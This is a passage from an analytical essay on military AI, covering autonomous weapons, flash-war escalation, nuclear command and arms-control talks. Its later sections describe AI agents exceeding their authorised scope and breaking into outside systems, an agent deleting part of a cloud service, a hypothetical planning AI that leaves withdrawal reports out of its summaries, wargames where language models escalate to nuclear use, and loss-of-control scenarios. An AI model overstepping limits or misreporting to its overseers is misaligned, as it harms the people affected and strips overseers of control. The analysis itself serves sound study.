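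ARI proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. This would stop the fastest offensive systems from firing before a person could react. It would do little to improve targeting decisions, since the officer who described spending 20 seconds on each name from Lavender was already taking four times the proposed minimum. A requirement to consult a source that the software had not used would be harder to enforce, but it would address the error that led to the school's destruction.

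After Minab, Palantir added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. This kind of automation doesn't change who makes the decision, and it gives the reviewer something to act on. Its value depends on whether it searches beyond the records that produced the target, and on whether staff come to treat a clean result as proof that the target is valid, as some apparently did with Maven.

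### Which decisions have moved, and why?

| System | What the machine does | The human's place | Main reason for delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot in automatic mode | Applies preset criteria and fires | On the loop, sometimes with only seconds to intervene | Speed and number of incoming weapons |
| Harpy | Finds and attacks a radar | Out of the loop after launch | Reaching radars without a pilot or a steady link |
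| Ukrainian drones with last-mile targeting | Steers to a target that a pilot has picked | In the loop until lock-on | Jamming |
| Lavender, as the officers described it | Lists people as militants | In the loop, with little real check | Volume |
| Maven in the Iran campaign | Proposes and ranks targets, matches weapons to them | In the loop, with checks of uncertain depth | Volume, then a timetable that the attacker set |

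Air defence is the only area where the other side's speed clearly forced people to hand over the decision to fire. Elsewhere the reasons are mixed, and several involve cost. In its exercises with Maven, the 18th Airborne Corps used a staff of 20 to do the work of 2,000, which is attractive however fast the fighting is. But a smaller staff also means far fewer people who might remember that a compound has become a school.

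People still decide whether to go to war, which campaign to fight, how many civilian deaths to accept and, under declared American policy, whether to use nuclear weapons. They also decide whether a lawful strike is wise. Summers explains that in British targeting a legal adviser asks whether the force could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser asks whether it should, because a lawful strike can still split a coalition or turn a neighbour into an enemy. No officer can make that judgement for 1,000 targets in a day, so a force that wants to hit that many has to judge whole categories of target at once, before anyone has looked at the individual sites.

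## What are the dangers when both sides decide at machine speed, and what limits have they agreed?

Even if a force has judged categories of target in advance, it does not know the rules its enemy has written. Each side can test its own software, but the two sides' systems may first interact in a crisis. Analysts worry most about a flash war, in which automated systems react to one another and escalate a clash before people can intervene.

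### How a flash war could start

Suppose states A and B keep drones and missile batteries around a disputed strait, and each lets its software return fire. The sequence below is invented, but a sensible commander might approve each rule in it.

1. One of A's drones loses its satellite signal and turns towards B's ships.
2. Two seconds later, B's software classifies the turn as the start of an attack and jams the drone.
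3. A's software treats jamming as a sign that missiles will follow, and points its targeting radars at B's ships.
4. B's software detects the radars and fires at them, destroying two of A's batteries and killing their crews.
5. A's remaining batteries fire at every B ship within range.
6. Five minutes after the drone turned, A's government learns that B has killed its soldiers, and B's government learns that A is sinking its ships. Both reports are true, and neither mentions the drone.

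Only the drone malfunctioned. By the time the two governments can intervene, people have died in battle, and learning how the fighting began might not make either government willing to stop.

How strongly each side responds determines whether such an exchange grows or fades. If A responds with a times the force of the attack it has just suffered, and B with b times, each full exchange multiplies the violence by a × b. The table starts with one missile and assumes a full exchange takes ten seconds.

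| a | b | a × b | Missiles per salvo after one minute | After two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 9 | 80 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 3 | 9 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 | Fading | Fading |

Real forces run out of missiles and targets within range, so no exchange could grow like this for long. The last row shows that one side can stop the escalation on its own if it answers each attack with a weaker one. Purely defensive systems add even less to the danger. When a ship's gun destroys an incoming missile, the other side loses a missile it had already fired, and its software has no new attack to respond to.

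### The crash of May 2010

Financial markets have already been through something similar. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by staff of the two main US market regulators, describes how a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 that afternoon to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tied to an index of American shares. The company had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

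High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The contract's price fell more than 5% in about four and a half minutes.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers came back when trading resumed, and the price soon began to recover.

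The pause did not protect individual shares, which traded elsewhere. Many firms had switched off their systems to find out what was happening, which left some shares with almost no buyers, and a few sold for a penny. Most prices had recovered by about 3 o'clock, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

Researchers still disagree about the causes of the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded in *The Flash Crash* (2017) that high-speed traders made the fall worse but did not start it. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to misleading the market with large orders that he meant to cancel, though how much he contributed to the crash is disputed. A third party could similarly use a fake signal to trigger a conflict between two armies' software.

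The Chicago exchange could stop the fall because it controlled the market. Its safeguard paused trading when prices moved too fast, so nobody had to identify the cause first, and no trader could keep selling during the pause. No authority can force two armies to pause. If one army stops firing for five seconds to work out what has happened, the other can use that time to destroy its launchers. The sinking of a ship also can't be reversed afterwards, as a trade can.

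Hill and Gerras warned that a small change at one desk could cause failures elsewhere in a single army's closely connected system. In a flash war, weapons and sensors would connect two such systems, and neither side's engineers would have seen the other side's system.

### Would armies behave like trading programs?

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), physicist Jürgen Altmann and political scientist Frank Sauer imagine two hostile swarms of autonomous weapons operating close together. Either swarm could destroy the other in moments, so each side would have to program its own to respond to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second. A glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame could then start the fighting. Altmann and Sauer also fear that swarms could threaten the forces a state relies on for nuclear retaliation. They want governments to agree on binding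 limits before such weapons spread.

Scharre makes a similar comparison with the stock market in "Army of None". He adds that people on the spot can consider the wider situation. A sentry who knows that his government is trying to end a crisis may hold fire when a patrol strays across the border, even if his orders would let him shoot. Software applies the rules it has, which may have been written months before the crisis.

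But software can also be more restrained than people. In 1962, Soviet officers shot down a U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's permission. A battery programmed not to fire would probably have let the plane pass. Automation would therefore help leaders who foresee the situation and choose cautious rules, but it could do great harm when they do not.

In *When Speed Kills* (2019), Michael Horowitz is more concerned with how people would behave before the fighting starts. He distinguishes the speed of autonomous weapons from the loss of human control over them. A government that expects to lose a war within hours has a reason to strike first in a crisis, even if people make every decision. But Horowitz also expects commanders to be wary of weapons they can't control, and he thinks uncertainty about what AI can do makes its overall effect hard to predict.

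These two dangers need different remedies. Requiring a person to approve each shot might prevent the accident in the strait, but it would not restrain a president who has decided to attack before the enemy's machines can. To reduce the fear of being struck first, a state would need forces that could survive such a strike.

As far as is publicly known, no flash war between armies has occurred, even though automated air defences have operated near rival forces for decades. This is only mildly reassuring, because those systems mostly shoot at incoming weapons and people have kept them under close limits. The risk would be much higher if rival forces automatically attacked each other's launchers, radars and ships.

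### What simulations have found

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame set in a near future where autonomous systems were common. The game involved the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and North Korea, and its human players could decide how much autonomy to give their forces. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. RAND also suggested that machines may be worse than people at recognising when an opponent is trying to de-escalate.

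This was a single game, and its designers decided how fast and capable the imaginary machines would be. It shows that experienced people can lose control in a plausible scenario without meaning to, but not how often this would happen.

Later researchers replaced the players with language models. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues published an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, in 2024. In each run, one model played all eight imaginary nations over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

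All five models escalated at times, often abruptly, and tended to build up their armed forces. A few runs ended in nuclear attacks. The least predictable was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. No responsible military would use such a model unaltered, and the developers have long since replaced all five, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

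*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) used a similar method to study targeting. Three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, took part in 90 simulated crises in three regions of the world. All three attacked civilian objects in some of the simulations. Llama chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 0.90, so an army's choice of model could greatly affect how many civilians it put at risk. The models also accepted more harm as the crises went on. Drinkall's measure of expected civilian casualties rose from an average of 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

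Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the best-known recent experiment, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of nuclear-armed states. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models played 21 games totalling 329 turns.

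At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. When it did, the opponent backed down only 18% of the time. No model surrendered or fully gave way. Payne also built in accidents that made an action more severe than the model had intended, and these occurred in 86% of the games. All-out nuclear war was rare.

Payne found that GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more willing to escalate under a deadline, when the game had a known final turn. Testing it only in open-ended games would have made it look like a cautious adviser.

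The 95% figure does not measure the chance that an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike, because the models' choices had no real consequences and the models may have treated the crisis as a strategy game. Payne also had no human players face the same situations, so his games cannot show whether people would have done better.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared 214 national security experts with teams of players simulated by AI models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models broadly agreed but differed significantly on particular actions and in their strategic tendencies. A model could therefore seem reliable in most exercises and still depart from expert judgment on a critical decision.

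None of the language-model experiments reproduced a flash war. The models took turns, so a faster one gained nothing, and no human was trying to catch up. Researchers could test the danger more directly by letting two automated forces respond to each other in real time while human commanders receive reports a few minutes late. They could vary the delay and measure how often the commanders stopped the fighting.

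### Minutes to decide on a nuclear attack

Nuclear warning is the hardest case because a mistake could kill millions of people and the time to decide really is short. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast may take 15 minutes or less. Officers first have to detect the launch, judge whether it is real and reach the president. If the president wants to fire land-based missiles before the incoming ones destroy them, he or she may have ten minutes or less to decide.

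AI might lengthen or shorten the time leaders have to decide. Software that confirmed a launch three minutes sooner could give the president three more minutes. But speakers at a 2026 forum on banning nuclear weapons warned that AI in defence systems could leave leaders less time to weigh their options and defuse a crisis (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). The outcome depends partly on whether commanders use the saved minutes to think or to strike sooner.

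Early-warning systems have raised serious false alarms. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve many more missiles, and ground radar had detected nothing. He reported the alarm as false. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches, much like the glint in Altmann and Sauer's example.

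A machine that retaliated on warning would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Suppose that a real surprise attack is likely once in 1,000 years and that the warning system produces one convincing false alarm every ten years. Of 101 convincing alarms, 100 would be false, so automatic retaliation would be a mistake about 99% of the time. Even if engineers made false alarms 100 times rarer, half the alarms would still be false. (The rates are illustrative.)

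In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service a system for retaliating after its leaders were dead, known as Perimeter or the "dead hand". David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how it worked. Soviet leaders would activate it in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and the links to the military leadership had failed, authority to retaliate would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. The designers considered leaving out the officers but decided to keep them.

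Perimeter may have reduced the pressure to decide quickly. Leaders who knew that their country could retaliate after their deaths had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. The system waited for explosions, which are much stronger evidence than a satellite signal. It also left the last step to people, although officers cut off from their commanders would have had little information to judge whether the system was right.

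In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American equivalent of Perimeter in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They argued that stealthy cruise missiles and fast, manoeuvrable hypersonic weapons were reducing warning time so much that a president might be unable to respond. The United States might therefore need an AI system, with responses decided in advance, that could detect an attack, decide how to respond and direct the nuclear forces. Unlike Perimeter, such a system would be valuable mainly for its speed.

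The most important objection is that the United States does not need to retaliate within minutes. Submarines hidden at sea could still retaliate hours or days later, after people had confirmed what happened. Lowther and McGiffin's concern is more serious if an attack could kill the president and cut the links to the submarines. But stronger communications and a clear line of succession would address that problem without letting software start a nuclear war.

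An automated system would also have almost no real experience to learn from. Johnson points out in a CSIS essay that AI would have to rely on synthetic simulations to predict how an adversary would behave in a nuclear crisis. If those simulations were built on a mistaken assumption about Russia or China, the system could reproduce the mistake and still pass every test. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre and strongly supported military AI, said in 2019 that nuclear command was the one area where he would pause.

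A rival might also build its own dead hand. Each system would then monitor the other side for signs of attack, as in the strait, but with nuclear weapons.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping took a step away from this danger in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not a treaty and does not provide for checking compliance. Launch procedures would be hard to inspect because they are among each country's most closely guarded secrets.

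Both countries give up little by making the promise, as long as some of their missiles would survive a first strike. Each would be foolish to let software start a nuclear war even if the other did, so verification matters less than in most arms agreements. A state has more reason to delegate the launch decision if its nuclear force is small and an enemy could destroy it quickly. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law calls for an "automatic and immediate" strike if an attack endangers its command system, but does not specify whether a machine or an officer would give the order.

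The Lima statement also covers only the decision itself. A president could keep full authority to launch while relying on software to identify the attack, estimate the damage and rank the responses. An adviser with eight minutes to confirm a warning would be hurried and under stress, and Johnson notes that people defer to machines more readily in those conditions.

A year later the UN General Assembly went further and demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, including those that use AI. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, nine against and 44 abstentions. The nine included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

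A vote against the resolution is not evidence that a government plans to automate its nuclear forces. Britain, France and the United States had publicly committed to human control in 2022. They may object to the resolution's scope, or to other states telling them how to run their arsenals. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, so a state could also vote in favour without changing anything.

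India told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and offered to turn its policy of never using them first into a legal agreement, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The two positions support each other, because a state that will only retaliate has less need to act on an unconfirmed warning. In December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine of those states had boycotted the conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

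### Votes and talks on other weapons

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in December 2024, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. A committee of the Assembly approved a further resolution in November 2025 by 166 votes to 5, with five abstentions. The United States and Russia opposed it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Governments have also held separate summits on responsible military AI. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of voluntary principles, but the United States and China did not.

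The main negotiations about autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. An expert group began drafting the elements of possible new rules in 2024. By September 2026, more than 70 states thought its text was a good enough basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group then reached consensus on the elements but did not decide whether they should be legally binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

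The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do next. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a rule book, but this failed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Any one of the 128 members can block a decision.

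The members agreed to work for two more years to "develop" an instrument, after some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts may recommend a binding protocol but do not have to. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" because a treaty remains possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had voted at the UN the month before to call for negotiations.

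The Geneva talks have therefore produced no new limit on any weapon so far. If the members do agree on one, rivals will find it hard to verify, because autonomy depends mostly on software settings. An army whose drones keep losing their radio links would also give up more under such a limit than one that fights mainly with piloted aircraft.

The talks also concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Rules on such weapons would probably not cover Maven, because people approve its targets, however little time they have to do so.

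The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. A predictability rule would help with a weapon that behaves unexpectedly on its own. It might not prevent the battle in the strait, where both sides' weapons followed their rules and only their interaction was unexpected.

Some observers told Reuters that states should consider a process outside the convention. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Many countries joined the resulting treaties, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could make them less respectable and harder to sell, but it would not slow the forces most likely to fight a flash war.

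### Five seconds for a person

ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* bases its proposed five-second minimum for a human decision largely on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers who had less than about three seconds could not form even a basic picture of the road, and their understanding kept improving until about seven seconds. ARI also cites research in which delays of around ten seconds in updating positions significantly worsened the identification of friendly forces in combat.

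An officer looking at a target on a screen may learn much less in five seconds than a driver who looks up from a phone, because the driver can see the road while the officer often sees only what the software has selected. ARI also cites the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado, and says the crew had under ten seconds. If the British board's estimate of about a minute was right, the crew had about 12 times the proposed five-second minimum and still made its mistake.

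The delay would still slow a flash war somewhat. In the first row of the earlier table, salvoes grow from one missile to 80 in two minutes. If one side adds five seconds to each of its responses, a full exchange takes 15 seconds and salvoes reach about 18 missiles over the same two minutes. If both sides add the delay, they reach about nine. Two minutes is very little time for governments to intervene, but an officer who noticed something odd could stop the escalation by refusing to fire.

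ARI accepts that the rule would put American forces at a disadvantage if China or Russia fought at machine speed without a similar rule. Hill and Gerras would see another drawback, since they argue that even small human delays can disrupt the timing between large numbers of uncrewed sensors and weapons. The exemption for urgent defence limits these drawbacks and is sensible, because intercepting missiles adds little to escalation. The waiver for commanders is more worrying, because they would be most likely to use it in a fast-moving crisis, when a flash war is most likely.

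A rival could not verify the five seconds from outside. It might time some responses in combat, but a poor radio link could also cause a slow response. The two sides could exchange computer logs, but the logs would reveal how their weapons work and might be forged. The United States could still adopt the rule alone to reduce its own mistakes, and one side's restraint can slow or stop a spiral.

Rules about visible behaviour are easier to check. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 that their warships would keep clear of each other and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021). It might keep armed drones a set distance from the other side's ships, or require them to turn away after a warning signal. Each navy could watch for violations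 with its own radar, but it would have to give up some close surveillance of its rival. A drone that had lost its satellite signal could also still come too close by accident.

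## If the AI systems were misaligned, could delegation made for speed be undone?

The fictional battle in the strait began with a malfunctioning drone, but a misaligned system could do as much harm even if its sensors and radio links worked perfectly. Operators who discovered that it had the wrong goals would want to take back the decisions they had delegated to it. In peacetime this might take some time and money, but they could lose a war if they did it while their rival was still deciding at machine speed.

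*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes catastrophic risks, which can harm around a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery, from existential risks, which do not allow recovery. Losing a fleet is neither catastrophic nor existential in this sense, because a navy can build another. Some AI-safety researchers fear that states could hand over so many decisions to AI, one reasonable step at a time, that they could no longer take them back.

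### Losing control without a takeover

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch (2021) tells stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine is responsible. "Multipolar" means that several powers have advanced AI. In his main story, companies adopt software that does their managers' work, and companies that refuse fall behind. The automated companies then trade with one another faster than regulators can follow. In other versions, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or the banks automate too, but humanity still dies out.

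Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues no matter who carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person usually catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than one member's.

The dispute with Anthropic is a small example of how the Pentagon could drop a supplier without reversing the delegation. The Pentagon says it no longer uses Claude in war, but its Maven system can run other companies' models, and nothing public suggests that officers took back the work Claude had been doing.

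Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues apply similar reasoning to war in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They argue that AI speeds up fighting, which makes AI more necessary. In their fictional example, officials ask AI systems for advice and find it better than their own. A new weapon then shortens the warning time before an attack, and military leaders reluctantly let the systems control retaliation. The leaders would prefer every country to automate less, but they do not trust their adversaries to hold back.

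Hendrycks and his colleagues suggest that such leaders might accept a 10% chance of human extinction to avoid a 99% chance of losing a war. If delegating removed the risk of defeat entirely, a leader who compared only expected losses would delegate unless extinction was at least 9.9 times as bad as defeat. Most people would think it far worse, but a leader who expected to die in a defeat might not. If both sides delegated and their risks were independent, the chance of extinction would be 19%, and neither side would have gained an advantage. However, the 99% is hypothetical, and the exercises with Link 16 and the Stryker brigade do not show that keeping human commanders makes defeat nearly certain.

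Competition can also affect which AI systems an army chooses. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* contrasts a system that never breaks the law with one that only avoids getting caught, and argues that the second has more options and may therefore win customers. Similarly, if an army tests two targeting programs and mainly measures cycle time, it will prefer the faster one, even if the other is slower because it refers doubtful cases to an officer.

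Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states and economies serve people partly because they need people. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd or stand aside during a coup. A government with automated forces would lose that check, and this could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions. Competition between states would be one of the pressures behind it. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that the loss of human influence could become "effectively irreversible", and says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

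All three works rely on reasoning and imagined scenarios rather than measurements of any army. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Competition alone does not explain why people would lose control, because if each state's AI faithfully served its government, the governments could tell their systems to help negotiate a slowdown. The argument therefore needs another condition, such as AI systems with the wrong goals or governments that cannot trust one another to slow down. In Critch's story, the companies' real objectives are hidden in networks that nobody can read, so misalignment is present from the start.

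### What a command needs to stay in control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, and can lose it at one level while keeping it at another. A general might lose control of a missile battery but still control the campaign.

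Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control. One is a continuous loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, which they compare to Boyd's OODA loop. The right-hand column below applies their list to a military command.

| What control requires | How a command that depends on fast AI could lose it |
|---|---|
| Setting goals and changing them | The system is too costly or too embedded to replace, so it keeps pursuing the old goal |
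| A working loop | Reports arrive late, officers freeze, or an order takes effect after the situation has changed |
| Enough capacity to deal with events | People check the system once a day while it acts every few minutes |
| Lower-level goals that serve higher ones | A program earns a high score in a way that works against the government's aim |

The capacity requirement includes time. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a guard who passes a door every three minutes leaves an intruder about two and a half minutes to break in unseen. Similarly, if planning software revises a plan every ten minutes and staff audit the software once a day, they must review 144 revisions at each audit. A fault that appeared just after the last audit would have affected nearly all of them.

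The staff may also have no independent evidence of a fault. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, warn that commanders often learn the effects of an operation through the same data systems that shaped the decision. If the software wrongly classifies a building as a headquarters and then records its destruction as a success, that record will seem to confirm the original choice. Annett and Giordano recommend continuous checks against conditions on the ground, but acknowledge that these use up some of the time the software saves. A command under pressure to move quickly will therefore be tempted to skip them.

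A command that finds a fault in its AI may be unable to return to its old pace. A corps that relied on a targeting staff of 20, as the 18th Airborne Corps did in its exercises with Maven, could not find and train hundreds more people in a week. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to stop investing in a skill once they think a machine will take it over. An army might therefore cut its planning courses before it knows that the software meant to replace its planners is reliable.

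The design of the force can make reversal even harder. A commander can direct three destroyers by radio if the software fails, but may have no practical way to direct dozens of small uncrewed vessels built on the assumption that software would coordinate them. Supply schedules can create a similar dependence if ships carry less fuel because the software reliably sends a tanker in time.

### A fault discovered in mid-crisis

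Suppose that A and B are in a crisis over an island, and that both governments want to avoid war. Each uses AI to position its forces, plan air patrols and schedule supplies, and each system can revise its whole plan in ten minutes. A's staff would need six hours to do the same by hand. (The case and its figures are invented.)

On the third morning, an analyst in A notices that the AI's summary left out B's overnight withdrawal of four ships. She checks the earlier summaries and finds two similar omissions. She doesn't know that the developers trained the system in exercises that rewarded it for keeping enemy launchers within range. It has learned to avoid pulling A's forces back, and it leaves out news that might lead officers to order a withdrawal.

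The analyst can think of three explanations: a software bug, false data planted by B, and a goal in the system that nobody intended. A restart might fix a bug but would not fix an unintended goal. Cutting off outside data would stop B's deception but leave A with less information. The engineers ask for 48 hours to compare the system's plans with the original reports. In that time the system will revise the plan 288 times, while officers working by hand could revise it eight times.

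A's commander considers switching the system off immediately. But two ships must refuel within four hours, and the staff would need six hours to write a new plan. Switching it off would also reduce patrols, and B's system would detect the change within minutes. If A explains why it is slowing down, B will learn that A is vulnerable, but without an explanation B may interpret the unfamiliar pattern as preparation for an attack.

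The commander's choice depends on three quantities. Let q be the probability that the system has the wrong goal, L the harm it would do if it did and A left it running, and S the harm A would suffer by slowing down alone. On these terms, the commander should switch the system off if:

q × L > S

If L is 100 and S is 30, the commander should switch the system off only if q is above 30%. If B slowed down too, S might fall to 5, which would lower the threshold to 5%. Suppose the analyst's discovery puts q at 20%. The commander would then switch the system off if B agreed to slow down, but would otherwise leave it running, despite a one in five chance that it is working against the government's aim.

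B has its own reason to help because it does not want a misaligned system to start a war. A could propose over a hotline that both sides hold their forces in place for two days. But A could also send that message as a trick to slow B down, and B cannot inspect A's software to check. B would be more likely to agree if it could see A's ships stop and if stopping did not leave its own ships exposed.

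The commander could also take back only some of the decisions. Officers might require approval for every movement towards B, but leave fuel schedules to the AI and keep the ships' guns on automatic against incoming missiles. This would slow A down much less than a full shutdown, but it would work only if A had built these functions to be separable. If a single model handled both fuel and force positions, officers who distrusted it on one would have little reason to trust it on the other.

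A hasty shutdown could do more damage than the fault itself. Chin and colleagues warn that people who lose some control may overreact and lose much more. In this case, a shutdown could leave ships without fuel and gaps in the patrols, and so tempt B to attack at once, when the crisis might otherwise have lasted another week without a shot.

### Would several AI-run powers be safer than one?

If a single power dominated the world and its military AI proved misaligned, that power could switch the system off and spend months finding the fault without fearing an attack by a rival. But if its leaders refused to act, or the system had already made them unable to, nobody outside would be strong enough to correct the mistake.

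The existence of several military powers would provide some protection against this. Rival intelligence services look for weaknesses in each other's systems and might notice strange behaviour that a proud or secretive government had missed. A state whose AI failed could also get help from an ally with a different system.

As the number of powers grows, it becomes more likely that at least one power's system fails and less likely that all of them do. Suppose each power's system has a 10% chance of a serious fault, and the faults are independent.

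| Number of powers | Chance that at least one system fails | Chance that every system fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% |

Five powers are much safer than one if the others can contain a single failure, but more dangerous if one failure can start a war that destroys them all. The speed of their systems affects which is more likely, because the others need time to recognise that a failure isn't a deliberate attack before they respond. Critch says that slow wars leave more chances for somebody to propose peace, but that a slow war could still kill everyone if each side kept building more autonomous weapons.

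The table also depends on the faults being independent. If all five systems shared the same flaw, the chance that every system failed would be 10%, the same as with one power, and no unaffected system would be left to help with recovery. Developers in different countries use similar methods and train on much of the same public text, so some shared flaws seem likely.

Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of how one AI system's behaviour can spread to others without any company copying its software. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself "Sydney" and became hostile or manipulative. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could get other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, to behave similarly. The harm was slight, and getting a model to imitate a character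 is different from finding that two armies' models share a dangerous goal.

Faults can spread even more easily within one army. *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, an essay critical of the speed doctrine, compares hacked machines with the Afghan soldiers who attacked American troops they served with. Each attack killed people in one place, but a fault or hostile code in shared software could affect every drone that used it. An army could reduce this danger by using different models for different tasks, but it would then have to test more models and get them to work together.

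Several powers seem better placed to recover than one if their systems differ and each can survive a short pause, but worse placed if their systems are similar and each must respond within minutes. Rivalry over speed makes the second situation more likely, because it shortens pauses and encourages each side to copy whatever makes the other faster.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had exceeded their authorised scope during cybersecurity tests and broken into outside organisations' systems. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until about a week after the attack had ended, a delay that would be far too long in a war fought at machine speed.

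OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic suspended some tests and riskier training for several weeks. After another agent escaped its limits in September, OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models, to last until it was confident in additional safeguards.

These pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the competitive argument. The two companies are close rivals in a very valuable market, and both stopped work that they wanted to continue. But a company that stops training a new model can usually keep selling its old ones, and its competitor will not attack it during the pause. The pauses therefore show that developers can reverse course when delay costs them money, but they are much weaker evidence that commanders could do so when they expect delay to get people killed.

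An obvious fault can also take hours to repair, even when no enemy is interfering. Chin and colleagues cite a December 2025 incident in which an AI agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud service, causing a regional outage of more than 13 hours. A ship whose navigation or defences failed during an attack might sink before a repair that long was finished.

The incidents do not show that present models have secret long-term aims. METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, judged that the agents in the July attack were mainly trying to work out how their test was scored. This is a serious failure to respect limits, but very different from a plan to take power. Grey and Segerie describe a more worrying possibility, in which a system behaves well during training and reveals other priorities once it is capable enough. They think current systems already show early examples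 of misaligned behaviour, but exploiting a flaw in a test is weak evidence of a lasting hidden goal.

Military users should still take the incidents seriously, because an agent can cause a disaster without having a secret aim. For example, one that treated its assigned limits as obstacles could fire on the wrong ship while trying to complete its mission.

### How much delegation would be hard to reverse?

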